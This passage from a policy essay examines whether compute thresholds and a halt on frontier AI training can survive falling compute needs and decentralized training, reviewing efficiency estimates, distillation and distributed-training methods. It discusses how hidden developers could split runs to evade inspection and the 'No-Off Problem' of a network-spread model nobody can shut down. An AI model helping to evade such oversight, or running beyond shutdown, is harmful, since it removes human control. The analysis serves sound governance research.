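Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, adds a practical objection in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including start-ups that nobody meant to regulate. If lawmakers raise the threshold, they miss small models that have become as capable as the large ones they originally worried about. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports the first point, with median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

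Scattered training also makes the rules easier to evade. Lawmakers had proposed that data centres check the identity of customers who used more than a certain amount of compute. Ball points out that an evader could learn from such a rule exactly how small to make the pieces of a split run. He does not expect the leading companies to hide their runs this way, and he thinks a run across millions of home computers is unlikely. But he notes that almost everyone in the field wants scattered training to improve. The big companies need it to find enough power, universities and start-ups could pool their few chips, and Chinese developers want to make the most of their chips under US export controls.

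Ball and Barnett largely agree about these trends but disagree about what governments should do. Ball thinks policymakers should assume by default that they do not control AI, and he fears that trying to control it would drive development underground, as the "War on Drugs" did with narcotics. He wants governments to build institutions that can keep order once the technology exists instead. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance whom Ansari cites, goes further. He regards AI compute as just distributed computing, so he thinks governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure.

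The best reply to Ball came from a reader commenting on Hyperdimensional. The commenter agreed that scattered training threatens compute thresholds and nearly every other form of AI governance with any force behind it. But the commenter argued that laws need enforcement, and that compute is "by far the nicest intervention point" because a government can shut down a data centre instead of jailing a company's staff, and chips, unlike people, have no rights.

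The comment explains persuasively why governments would choose chips, but it does not show that chip control will keep working. If scattered training succeeded as Ball imagines, the alternatives to chip control might be even worse for people who want a halt and for people who value privacy. Mueller's objection is weaker while dangerous training takes thousands of specialised chips, since governments can watch those without watching all computers. It becomes stronger as the number needed falls.

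### The case for letting training scatter

Some people want Ball's scenario to happen, including Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, a company that develops methods for many independent participants to train a model together. The company's business depends on this kind of training succeeding. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Long describes the goal as a publicly owned and uncensored rival to the "emerging oligopoly" of AI companies. In *A Third Path* (2025), he complains that open-source AI exists only because rich corporations give away weights, and that outsiders cannot inspect the training data or afford their own training run.

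He describes the alternative in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). Participants would lend their chips to a shared training run and receive part ownership of the model. The network would divide the weights among them so that nobody held a full copy, and people could use the model only through the network. Extracting the complete model would have to take more compute than training it from scratch. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2025), by Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, presents a framework meant to prevent any one participant from obtaining the full weights.

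Long thinks that payment could attract far more compute than goodwill. The volunteer project Folding@home peaked at about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 2020, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could reach roughly 300 times that. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times as much as Meta's chips would draw. Bitcoin mining shows that people will assemble enormous numbers of machines for profit, but not that those machines could train a model, because miners hardly need to communicate with each other. Long conceded in 2024 that no system had all the features he considered necessary at the scale of a leading model.

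He argues that scattered training would lower the risks from advanced AI for several reasons:

- A few companies would no longer decide what billions of people learn from AI tutors, and there would be less pressure to race, because developers would gain more by pooling compute than by competing.
- Smaller countries could own part of a leading model instead of depending on one made abroad.
- Participants would know the training data and methods, so nobody could secretly plant harmful behaviour in the model.
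- Nobody could remove the safeguards from a private copy, and changes to the shared model would need the participants' agreement.

Long weighs these benefits against what he calls the No-Off Problem, which he considers the most significant long-term risk of his approach. An operator can cut the power to a data centre, but a model spread across many participants would keep running as long as enough of them stayed online. They would be earning money from it, and would be less willing to leave as it became more capable. Outsiders might sabotage a dangerous training run by joining it and submitting bad updates, though they would lose the deposits required to join. If the network could check every contribution efficiently, the sabotage would fail, and someone might have to cut the communication lines.

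The benefits Long describes mainly concern misuse and the abuse of power. They offer little protection if the danger lies in the model itself, which is MIRI's main worry. His scheme would solve one of Barnett's problems, since no participant could hide a complete copy, but only by leaving no one able to turn the model off. In the workshop version of the paper, Long says that decentralization gets around centralized governance. His paper still poses a problem for advocates of a halt. They find it useful that a dozen companies own most of the necessary chips, because inspectors have few places to visit. Long considers that concentration dangerous, and a halt that kept the chips in those few hands could make it permanent.

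### Five points in dispute

These camps differ partly over values, such as how much central power people should accept to avoid a catastrophe. They also disagree on five points that evidence could help to settle:

1. **How fast compute needs fall.** Pilz and colleagues' critical period could last years or only months, depending on the rate. Hooker doubts that anyone can forecast what a given amount of compute will produce, which would make the length of the period a guess as well.
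2. **How far training can spread.** Erdil and Heim expect leading runs to need large sites and fast links. Ball can imagine thousands of locations, and Long hopes for a worldwide network of ordinary machines.
3. **How many chips and sites a halt must cover.** A dozen owners would be enough if only leading runs were dangerous. If a few hundred chips could train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to find every group of that size, including those that someone had split among several buildings.
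4. **Whether a halt would slow the erosion.** Pilz and colleagues expect cheaper training to keep spreading abilities during a long pause, and Ball expects prohibition to drive the work out of sight. Scher and colleagues hope that restricting research would slow the new methods down.
5. **What delay costs.** Barnett thinks governments could lose the chance to halt without noticing. If leading runs stay visible, governments can wait longer, and if compute is already a bad proxy for danger, starting early would mostly build machinery around the wrong measure.

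## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Barnett's range runs from a 3-fold to a 60-fold fall each year, and the difference compounds. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years at the low rate and about 5 × 10²⁰ at the high one. The first figure is still above the draft treaty's threshold for banning training, and the second is about a twentieth of its threshold for reporting.

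The two ends of the range come from different methods and different sets of models, and they partly measure different things.

### Fixing a level and tracking the record

The simplest method starts from a fixed level of performance, such as 80 per cent on a test. Researchers list the models that have reached it, with their release dates and the compute that went into training them. They keep only the record-setters, meaning models that reached the level with less compute than any earlier one, and draw a trend line through them. If the record falls from *C*₁ to *C*₂ over *t* years, the yearly factor is

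*g* = (*C*₁ / *C*₂)^(1/*t*)

and the compute needed halves every 12 × log 2 / log *g* months. A factor of 3 a year means a halving about every seven and a half months, and a factor of 60 means one every two months.

The answer depends heavily on which test and which models the researchers choose. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Knowledge test | Maths test |
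|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 80% | 50% |
| B | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 80% | 50% |
| C | January 2026 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 80% | 50% |
| D | January 2026 | 4 × 10²³ | 65% | 50% |

The least compute known to reach 50 per cent on the maths test fell from B's 4 × 10²⁴ to D's 4 × 10²³ in a year, a factor of 10. For 80 per cent on the knowledge test, the factor is only 2, because D falls short of that score. Perhaps D's developer filled its training data with maths problems. If B's developer had never disclosed its compute, researchers would have had to start from A, and the two factors would have doubled to 20 and 4, even though nobody's algorithms had changed.

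Real data have the same problems. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in one dataset to pass a certain score, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed it with much less estimated compute. The drop was too large to come from discoveries made in that week. Many companies also keep their training compute secret, so the true starting point is often missing.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the measured rate of progress also depends on how difficult the target is. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. An easier target would have made progress look slower, because early developers could have reached it just by adding compute. Early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a much harder target, and nearly all the progress would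 then have seemed to come from better algorithms.

Researchers can avoid some of this by fitting an equation to all the models at once, linking compute, date and performance. That uses more of the data, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the equation describes the relationship between the three.

### Three estimates

The low end of Barnett's range comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives a higher figure. The high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher also led the work on the draft treaty.

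| Estimate | Data | Measure of performance | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | About 231 models, 2012–2023 | Predicting the next word of standard texts | About 3 | About 2 to 5 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | One score combining the benchmarks | About 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Up to 80 models, 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 16 or about 60 | 2 to 200 |

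The 2024 study began with a known scaling law for the errors a language model makes:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L* is the error, *N* the number of weights and *D* the amount of training text. *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that better algorithms act like extra weights and extra text, both growing at a steady rate. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the sum of the two growth rates is the rate at which training becomes more efficient. They tested about 90 versions of the equation on models they had left out of the fitting, and their preferred version implied that compute needs halve every 8.4 months.

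The 2024 study's figure covers only pre-training, so it leaves out fine-tuning, better prompting and other later improvements to a model. The equation also assumes that all developers in a given year are equally skilled. If those with the most compute also have the best methods, it can attribute the effect of one advantage to the other. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by one of the study's researchers, the critic Parker Whitfill showed that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with updated data kept the central figure of 3 but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

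For the 2025 estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues first put 1,324 benchmark scores on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability and *F* its training compute. The slope *k* is the benefit of extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they looked within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

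This figure depends on a slope, *k*, estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of about 4, while Llama 3.1 gives about 20. A lower *k* means that extra compute helps less, so the equation attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different and were more suspicious of its result, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

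Scher returned to the simpler method, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Scher drew a separate trend line for every fifth point on the index. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year on an average weighted toward the lines Scher trusted most.

None of these lines rests on more than eight record-setting models. Most of the better-supported ones show the compute needed falling by a factor of 9 to 26 a year, but one gives about 30,000 and another 2. The method is also biased, because a model whose compute is underestimated becomes a false record-holder, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200 a year because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong, and Scher corrected them by hand.

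A commenter objected that the result depended on Grok-3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without those two models and got 44 for the weighted average and the same 16 for the median. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. Both then forecast how far the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall in the year to September 2026. Scher guessed 20-fold and the commenter about 13-fold, a small difference compared with the range Barnett cites.

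Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as its 2020 model GPT-3 but does far better on a broad knowledge test. This simple comparison implies a somewhat lower factor of 2 to 5 a year.

### Catching up and moving ahead

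Scher measured what the title calls catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much better the best models would get if compute stayed the same and only the methods improved. It is harder to measure because researchers have to estimate how well an older method would have performed at a scale nobody tried.

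Catching up to a capability is usually faster than getting there first. The first developer has to find out whether the capability is possible and which of many promising ideas work at full size, while later developers know it can be done and can often read how. They can also use the first developer's finished model to write training material for their own. The first developer may also have used far more compute than necessary, making it easy for others to use less.

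If the dangerous model already exists, the catch-up rate matters more to a halt because it determines how soon someone with little compute could build an equivalent. If it doesn't exist yet, frontier progress matters more because a secret developer would have nothing to copy and would have to surpass every known model with little compute.

A secret developer would need both kinds of progress. Suppose the best models today took 10²⁶ FLOP and a dangerous one would take 10²⁷ with the same methods. A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP to spend would first need a hundredfold gain in efficiency to match today's best models. This would take about 1.7 years at Scher's median catch-up rate of 16 times a year. The remaining tenfold gain would take another 1.3 years at the Rosetta Stone rate of 6 times a year, for a total of about three years. The whole gain would take two and a half years at the catch-up rate,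 or almost four at the Rosetta Stone rate. These estimates depend on the accuracy of both rates, but they show how a plan that used the catch-up rate for everything could underestimate the time available.

The calculation also assumes that methods would keep improving at the same pace during a halt, which restrictions on research might prevent.

### Compute hidden in a teacher

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. These outputs can be worked answers or the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word, which carry more information than raw web text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer weights and about 3 per cent of the training compute.

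That 3 per cent leaves out the compute that trained the teacher. If training a teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP and training its student took 10²⁴, a database would usually list the student at 10²⁴, and a trend line would show a hundredfold gain in efficiency. Yet a developer starting from nothing would have needed 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce that student. Using training data written by a larger model can leave compute uncounted in the same way.

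Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate, though developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation. Scher included them, reasoning that anyone trying to catch up will use existing models if they can. An inspector should also include them when the teacher model is public, because a secret developer can download a capable model and then needs only enough compute to run it and train the student.

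Distillation is much less useful for going beyond the teacher model. Epoch AI points out in its essay that if the largest existing models took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation could reproduce their abilities with less compute but would not produce higher ones with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. A commenter on Scher's post suggested that if most of the catch-up gains came from distillation, the consequences for governance would be less dire, because somebody would first have to train the large model. This is a good argument for a halt that begins before dangerous models exist. It does not apply to abilities that public models already have, and companies can protect only the models they keep to themselves from distillation, by restricting who may use them.

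DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI's essay attributes this to generally fast progress, especially if DeepSeek also relied heavily on distillation. An outsider who saw only DeepSeek's own compute could not tell how much general progress and distillation had each contributed.

### Compute moved from training to use

Developers train reasoning models, usually with reinforcement learning, to write out their working, which can run to thousands of words per question. Scores on standard maths tests rise steadily each time the length of the working multiplies, so each further improvement takes more compute than the last. The training figure does not include the compute used to answer questions this way.

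Ho and Berg estimated in 2025, as Epoch AI's essay reports, that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and maths tests as they would have from ten times more pre-training compute. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show the effect on measured efficiency. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ and scored higher, equivalent to an efficiency gain of around 47-fold a year. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens (pieces of words) to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, against 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the tests cost $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one.

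Reasoning explains why the newer model came out ahead with an eleventh of the training compute. It accounts for only part of the gain, because the two models performed about equally well on other tests before any reasoning training.

Scher does not think this extra computing is a serious flaw in the estimate, because most dangerous tasks would still be cheap. In one experiment, language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The commenter who had questioned the method replied that current models are far from catastrophic, so it is better to look at the hardest useful tasks they can do now, where the cost of running them does matter. Both points matter for a halt. Even a small hidden cluster could produce a few long answers, but a secret group that wanted AI to do years of research would need a great deal of inference, and a small cluster might not supply enough.

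Prices also suggest slower progress than Scher's headline figure. The cost per token for a given score fell about 82-fold a year in Scher's data, but newer models use far more tokens. *Price of Progress*, a separate study by Gundlach and others that Scher cites, allowed for this and found that the cost of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After also allowing for cheaper hardware and looking only at open models, the study put the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year.

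That matches the 2024 estimate almost exactly, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports a similar guess, a factor of about 4 a year, from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2024 study measured the compute needed to train a model to predict text, while the price study measured what users pay for answers. A method could reduce one without changing the other.

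### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even a tenfold improvement each year is hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate it should use compute about a million times as efficiently. But according to Epoch AI's essay, the two models do not look that different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the missing gains by experiment. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. The components included the functions inside the network, the way it keeps track of word order, and the method that adjusts the weights. Most of the replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

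The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain when they combined the changes. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and designs that use only part of the network at a time raised the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 study, by contrast, implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

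Gundlach and colleagues found most of the difference by varying the size of the runs. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, improves faster than the LSTM as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and calculated a 352-fold advantage for an early Transformer.

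The gain from a second change also grew with scale. Developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and in 2022 researchers worked out a better balance between the two, known as Chinchilla scaling. At 2023 scale, this cut the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7. All the other tested improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

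Their total works out to about 2.1 a year, and part of that came from companies buying more chips. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms might have yielded a 20-fold gain in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware over ten years.

Clusters that count as small under the draft treaty are still large enough to gain substantially from new algorithms. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP within weeks, which is a million times the 10¹⁶ in the example above and close to the 2023 figure. At that scale, a secret developer would already get almost all the known benefits of the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

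The findings matter more for future improvements. If the next important method helps mainly above 10²⁵ FLOP, a secret developer with 10²⁴ would gain less from it than the leading companies. A rate that researchers measure on ever larger models would then overstate how fast the small developer can improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them, so progress on fixed compute eventually stops. The paper also says that people short of compute might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do.

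Gundlach and colleagues also show that measured progress can depend on the baseline. They considered a series of increasingly large modern models that use only part of the network at a time. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of the series rises by about 63 per cent a year, but measured against ordinary Transformers, the gain stays at a factor of 2. Governments planning a halt would want the comparison with Transformers, because it measures the gain over current methods.

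The study's main weakness is its extrapolation. The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and the LSTM results must be extrapolated across roughly five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 scale. A modest error in the slope would change the result greatly, though the two large changes still accounted for most of the improvement when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25 per cent. They ran no experiments on training data and covered methods only up to 2023, so they missed most of the gains from reasoning. Epoch AI's essay notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, so scale alone cannot explain the improvement.

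### Better data

Data may explain much of what the experiments left out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of changing the model, from GPT-2 to the 2024 open model OLMo-2, separately from the effect of changing its training text. The older text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer text came from scrapes of the whole internet, from which another program selected the passages most likely to help. They conclude that data account for most of the progress, but warn against inferring that work on the models mattered little.

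Better data can make a model look more efficient than it is in general. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) contrasts Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of artificial maths, code and multiple-choice questions, with Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests for that. Part of the gap between the two on maths and code therefore reflects the choice of test, like the gap between C and D in the invented example.

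That bias would mislead someone estimating general progress, but it should reassure an inspector less. A secret developer who wanted a model for cyberattacks would not need it to improve at everything, and could choose the training data to suit. The compute needed for one dangerous skill could therefore fall faster than average. The developer would still have to obtain the data, and suitable material for a rare or secret skill may not exist.

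### Open models as a check

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. If compute needs barely fell, open models should be much further behind, so the short lag better fits the higher estimates of how fast those needs fall.

The four-month lag does not give a rate, however, because it does not show how much compute the open developers used. If a developer matched a four-month-old model with half its compute, the compute needed would be falling by a factor of 2³, or 8, per year. With a tenth of the compute, the factor would be 1,000. A developer that used as much compute as the original could also trail by four months because it started later or had to wait for chips, with no improvement in efficiency. Distillation from the leading model, or training aimed at the benchmarks used to measure the lag, could also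 shorten it.

The lag also matters to a halt because it suggests that a capable teacher model will be freely available within months of the leading companies' best work. A secret developer could therefore usually use distillation to get close to the frontier.

Newer work has not narrowed the range much. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines whether AI could accelerate its own development without more chips. He takes the rate of efficiency progress from existing studies, whose estimates differ by a factor of ten. That rate accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in his result, while all the other inputs together account for 24 per cent.

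The compute needed for abilities that existing models already have probably falls about tenfold a year, and possibly faster where distillation works well. For abilities that no model has yet reached, the evidence suggests a slower decline, perhaps between twofold and tenfold a year. Even a twofold annual decline would cut the compute needed for a dangerous model 32-fold in five years.

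## How far training can be spread across sites

How far a developer can divide a training run among sites depends mostly on the number of sites and the links between them. Companies have trained models with hundreds of billions of weights across sites 1,000 kilometres apart with almost no loss of speed. Networks of independent owners have trained smaller models over the internet, with up to about twenty groups of chips working at a time.

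### Why training normally needs fast links

Nodes that train one model together usually use data parallelism, in which each node keeps a full copy of the weights. At every step, each node runs different examples through its copy and computes a gradient, a list of how much to change each weight, with one number per weight. The nodes then average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical.

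Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take over home internet connections, which typically upload at about 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps. With 32 bits for each weight, sending out one gradient and receiving the average would take

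2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The whole run would take about 5,000 years. For the nodes to finish each exchange within ten minutes, the model could have only about 600 million weights.

The same arithmetic shows what a developer can change. If the data travels while the nodes keep computing, the link speed that each node needs is roughly

speed = 2 × *N* × *b* × *s* / (*H* × *t*)

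*N* is the number of weights, *b* the number of bits per value, *s* the share of values a node sends, *H* the number of steps between exchanges, and *t* the time each step takes. In ordinary data parallelism, *s* and *H* are both 1. A developer who exchanges updates every 100 steps and uses 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the traffic 400-fold. A node with more chips finishes each step sooner, so it needs a faster link.

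### Fast links between a company's own sites

A large company can buy better links. Microsoft said in 2025 that its long-distance network for AI data centres could carry up to 400 terabits per second, almost seven million times the upload speed of a home connection.

NVIDIA measured how much distance slows training with Nemotron-4, a language model with 340 billion weights. It trained the model first on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back. Training across both sites ran at more than 96 per cent of the single-site speed, and the chips reached 49 per cent of their peak speed instead of 51.

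The chips at each site combined their gradients before sending anything over the long link, which greatly reduced the traffic. The software also cut the data into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing. The sites still exchanged gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, so the distance should not have made the finished model worse.

The test used only two sites, each with about 1,500 chips. It shows that a company can get around a shortage of electricity in one place, but not that anyone can train over ordinary connections.

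### Exchanging updates less often

Developers without such links usually start with DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", a method from Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every node starts from the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each node trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the data and ends up with slightly different weights, *θₘ*.
3. Each node sends the difference, *θ* − *θₘ*, and the nodes average these differences into a single update, *Δ*.
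4. A second optimizer, the rule that turns an update into new weights, applies *Δ* to *θ*. All the nodes then start again from the result.

DiLoCo's second optimizer adds momentum when it subtracts *Δ*, so part of the previous rounds' movement carries over into the next. This gives a much better model than subtracting *Δ* alone, which would leave every node with the average of all the weights. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported in *DiLoCo* that eight nodes trained this way did as well as fully synchronized ones while communicating 500 times less.

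The copies of the model drift apart while the nodes train separately, so the result differs from that of ordinary training and can be worse. Longer gaps between exchanges reduce traffic but give the copies more time to drift.

### Sending less and hiding the wait

Developers can also compress each update, for example by rounding every value to fewer bits. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model of 2 billion weights in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09 per cent, but 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent and 1 bit by 83 per cent.

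Nodes can also send only the largest changes. Each node records what it left out and adds that to its next update, so a small change that keeps pointing the same way is eventually sent. This technique, called error feedback, probably explains how some developers have managed with 2 bits.

Covenant-72B, a model that independent owners trained over the internet, used all of these methods. Its nodes sent 64 out of every 4,096 values, with 2 bits for each value and 12 more to mark its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The nodes also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so the total traffic was more than 4,000 times smaller than with ordinary data parallelism.

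DiLoCo lowers the total traffic but not the peak, because the whole update still has to cross the link at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different steps. The nodes keep training while a fragment is being sent and apply the averaged result a few steps late. Epoch AI estimates the combined reduction from DiLoCo, 4-bit values and this overlap of training and communication at about 100-fold.

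Prime Intellect could have trained INTELLECT-1 over much slower links if the nodes had exchanged updates while computing. Instead, they computed for about 38 minutes, then stopped for about 7 to exchange updates, sending 8 bits for each of the model's 10 billion weights. Completing the exchange in 7 minutes takes a link of roughly 380 megabits per second. Spreading it over the 38 minutes of computing would take only about 70, little more than a typical home upload speed.

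### Dividing the model, and dividing reinforcement learning

All of these methods require each node to have enough memory for the whole model. Pipeline parallelism removes this requirement by giving each node only a few of the model's layers. Each node passes its results to the node with the next layers, and the corrections travel back along the same path.

This method suits large models, though it sounds worse for slow links. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that nodes pass to each other but quadruples the calculation within each node, so communication takes a smaller share of the time in a larger model. Pluralis, whose founder wants training to escape central control, also compresses the data passed between layers by a factor of up to 100. It has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, and one with 7.5 billion on a volunteer network. The method matters for a halt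 because it could get around the memory limit in the draft treaty.

Reinforcement learning is easier to disperse, as Transformer's article warned, because some machines can generate attempts at tasks while others update the model. The machines generating attempts can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for the newest weights.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning to further train QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights, across more than 800 nodes. According to Epoch AI, it was the largest decentralized run of its kind up to the end of 2025. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, partly because the system discarded batches of attempts that the model could not learn from. Machines with modest connections could therefore do four-fifths of the work,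 but the other fifth was still needed to update the weights. Prime Intellect returned to centralized training for INTELLECT-3, a larger run.

### What more nodes cost

The drift between copies gets worse as the number of nodes rises. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on up to eight nodes that exchanged updates every 30 steps, and tuned the settings for each combination. The table shows how DiLoCo changed the model's prediction error compared with ordinary training on the same amount of text.

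| Weights | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of nodes and shrinks as the model gets larger. Two nodes did slightly better than ordinary training at the largest size, and further runs with 4 and 10 billion weights confirmed this. The eight-node results fall short of the original claim that training on eight nodes carries no penalty.

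A rise of 1 or 2 per cent in prediction error sounds trivial, but it takes a lot of compute to remove. Epoch AI uses the study to estimate that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to get the same model. If each further eightfold increase in nodes costs the same again, the penalty is

penalty = 1.5^(log *M* / log 8)

where *M* is the number of nodes. At 10,000 nodes it comes to about 6.

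This may be too pessimistic for large models. In the study's own results, the 2.4-billion-weight model trained on eight nodes was about as good as an ordinary run with four-fifths of the compute, a penalty of about 1.25. The penalty is about 1.4 compared with a single-site run that also uses DiLoCo's second optimizer, which helps even when there is nothing to synchronize. Extrapolating these figures to 10,000 nodes gives a penalty of about 3 to 4.

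None of these estimates is well supported at that scale, because the experiments used at most eight nodes. If 10,000 nodes shared DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each would have about 6,300 tokens per step, or about three passages of the length that Charles and colleagues used. Updates based on so little text would be very noisy.

Another reason for caution is that averaging updates from many nodes shrinks them. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the updates are almost at right angles to each other, so the average of *M* updates of the same length *R* has a length of only about *R*/√*M*. With 16 nodes, that is a quarter of the length, and with 10,000 it would be a hundredth. They dealt with this by averaging the lengths and the directions separately. On a 2-billion-weight model with 16 nodes, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5, about the same as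 with eight nodes. The average on image tests rose from 28.2 to 33.6 but stayed below the 37.6 that eight nodes reached. They expect larger models and longer training to reduce this gap.

Spreading training across a moderate number of sites slows it more than it prevents it. The forty hidden rooms described earlier would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. If every eightfold increase in nodes multiplied the time needed to train a model of the same quality by 1.25, the run would take nine months, and with a factor of 1.5 it would take a year. This assumes that the links between rooms were fast enough and that the model fitted into each room's memory.

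### Google's sites on ordinary links

The Google researchers who developed DiLoCo have since tested it between the company's own data centres. In earlier versions, every node had to finish a round before any could continue, so one broken machine could stop the run. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this dependence by letting each group of chips, called a learner, train at its own pace. Learners send fragments of their weights to a central program, which waits briefly for as many learners as it can get, combines what has arrived and sends out the new fragment. A learner that breaks down can catch up later by copying the state of a working one.

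*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2026) reports using this system to train a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is about what existing internet connections between data centres can supply. The run was more than 20 times as fast as ordinary synchronized training over the same links. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning an ordinary run across regions would have reserved more bandwidth. The more useful finding is that the eight learners ran at about the same speed across the country as in one place.

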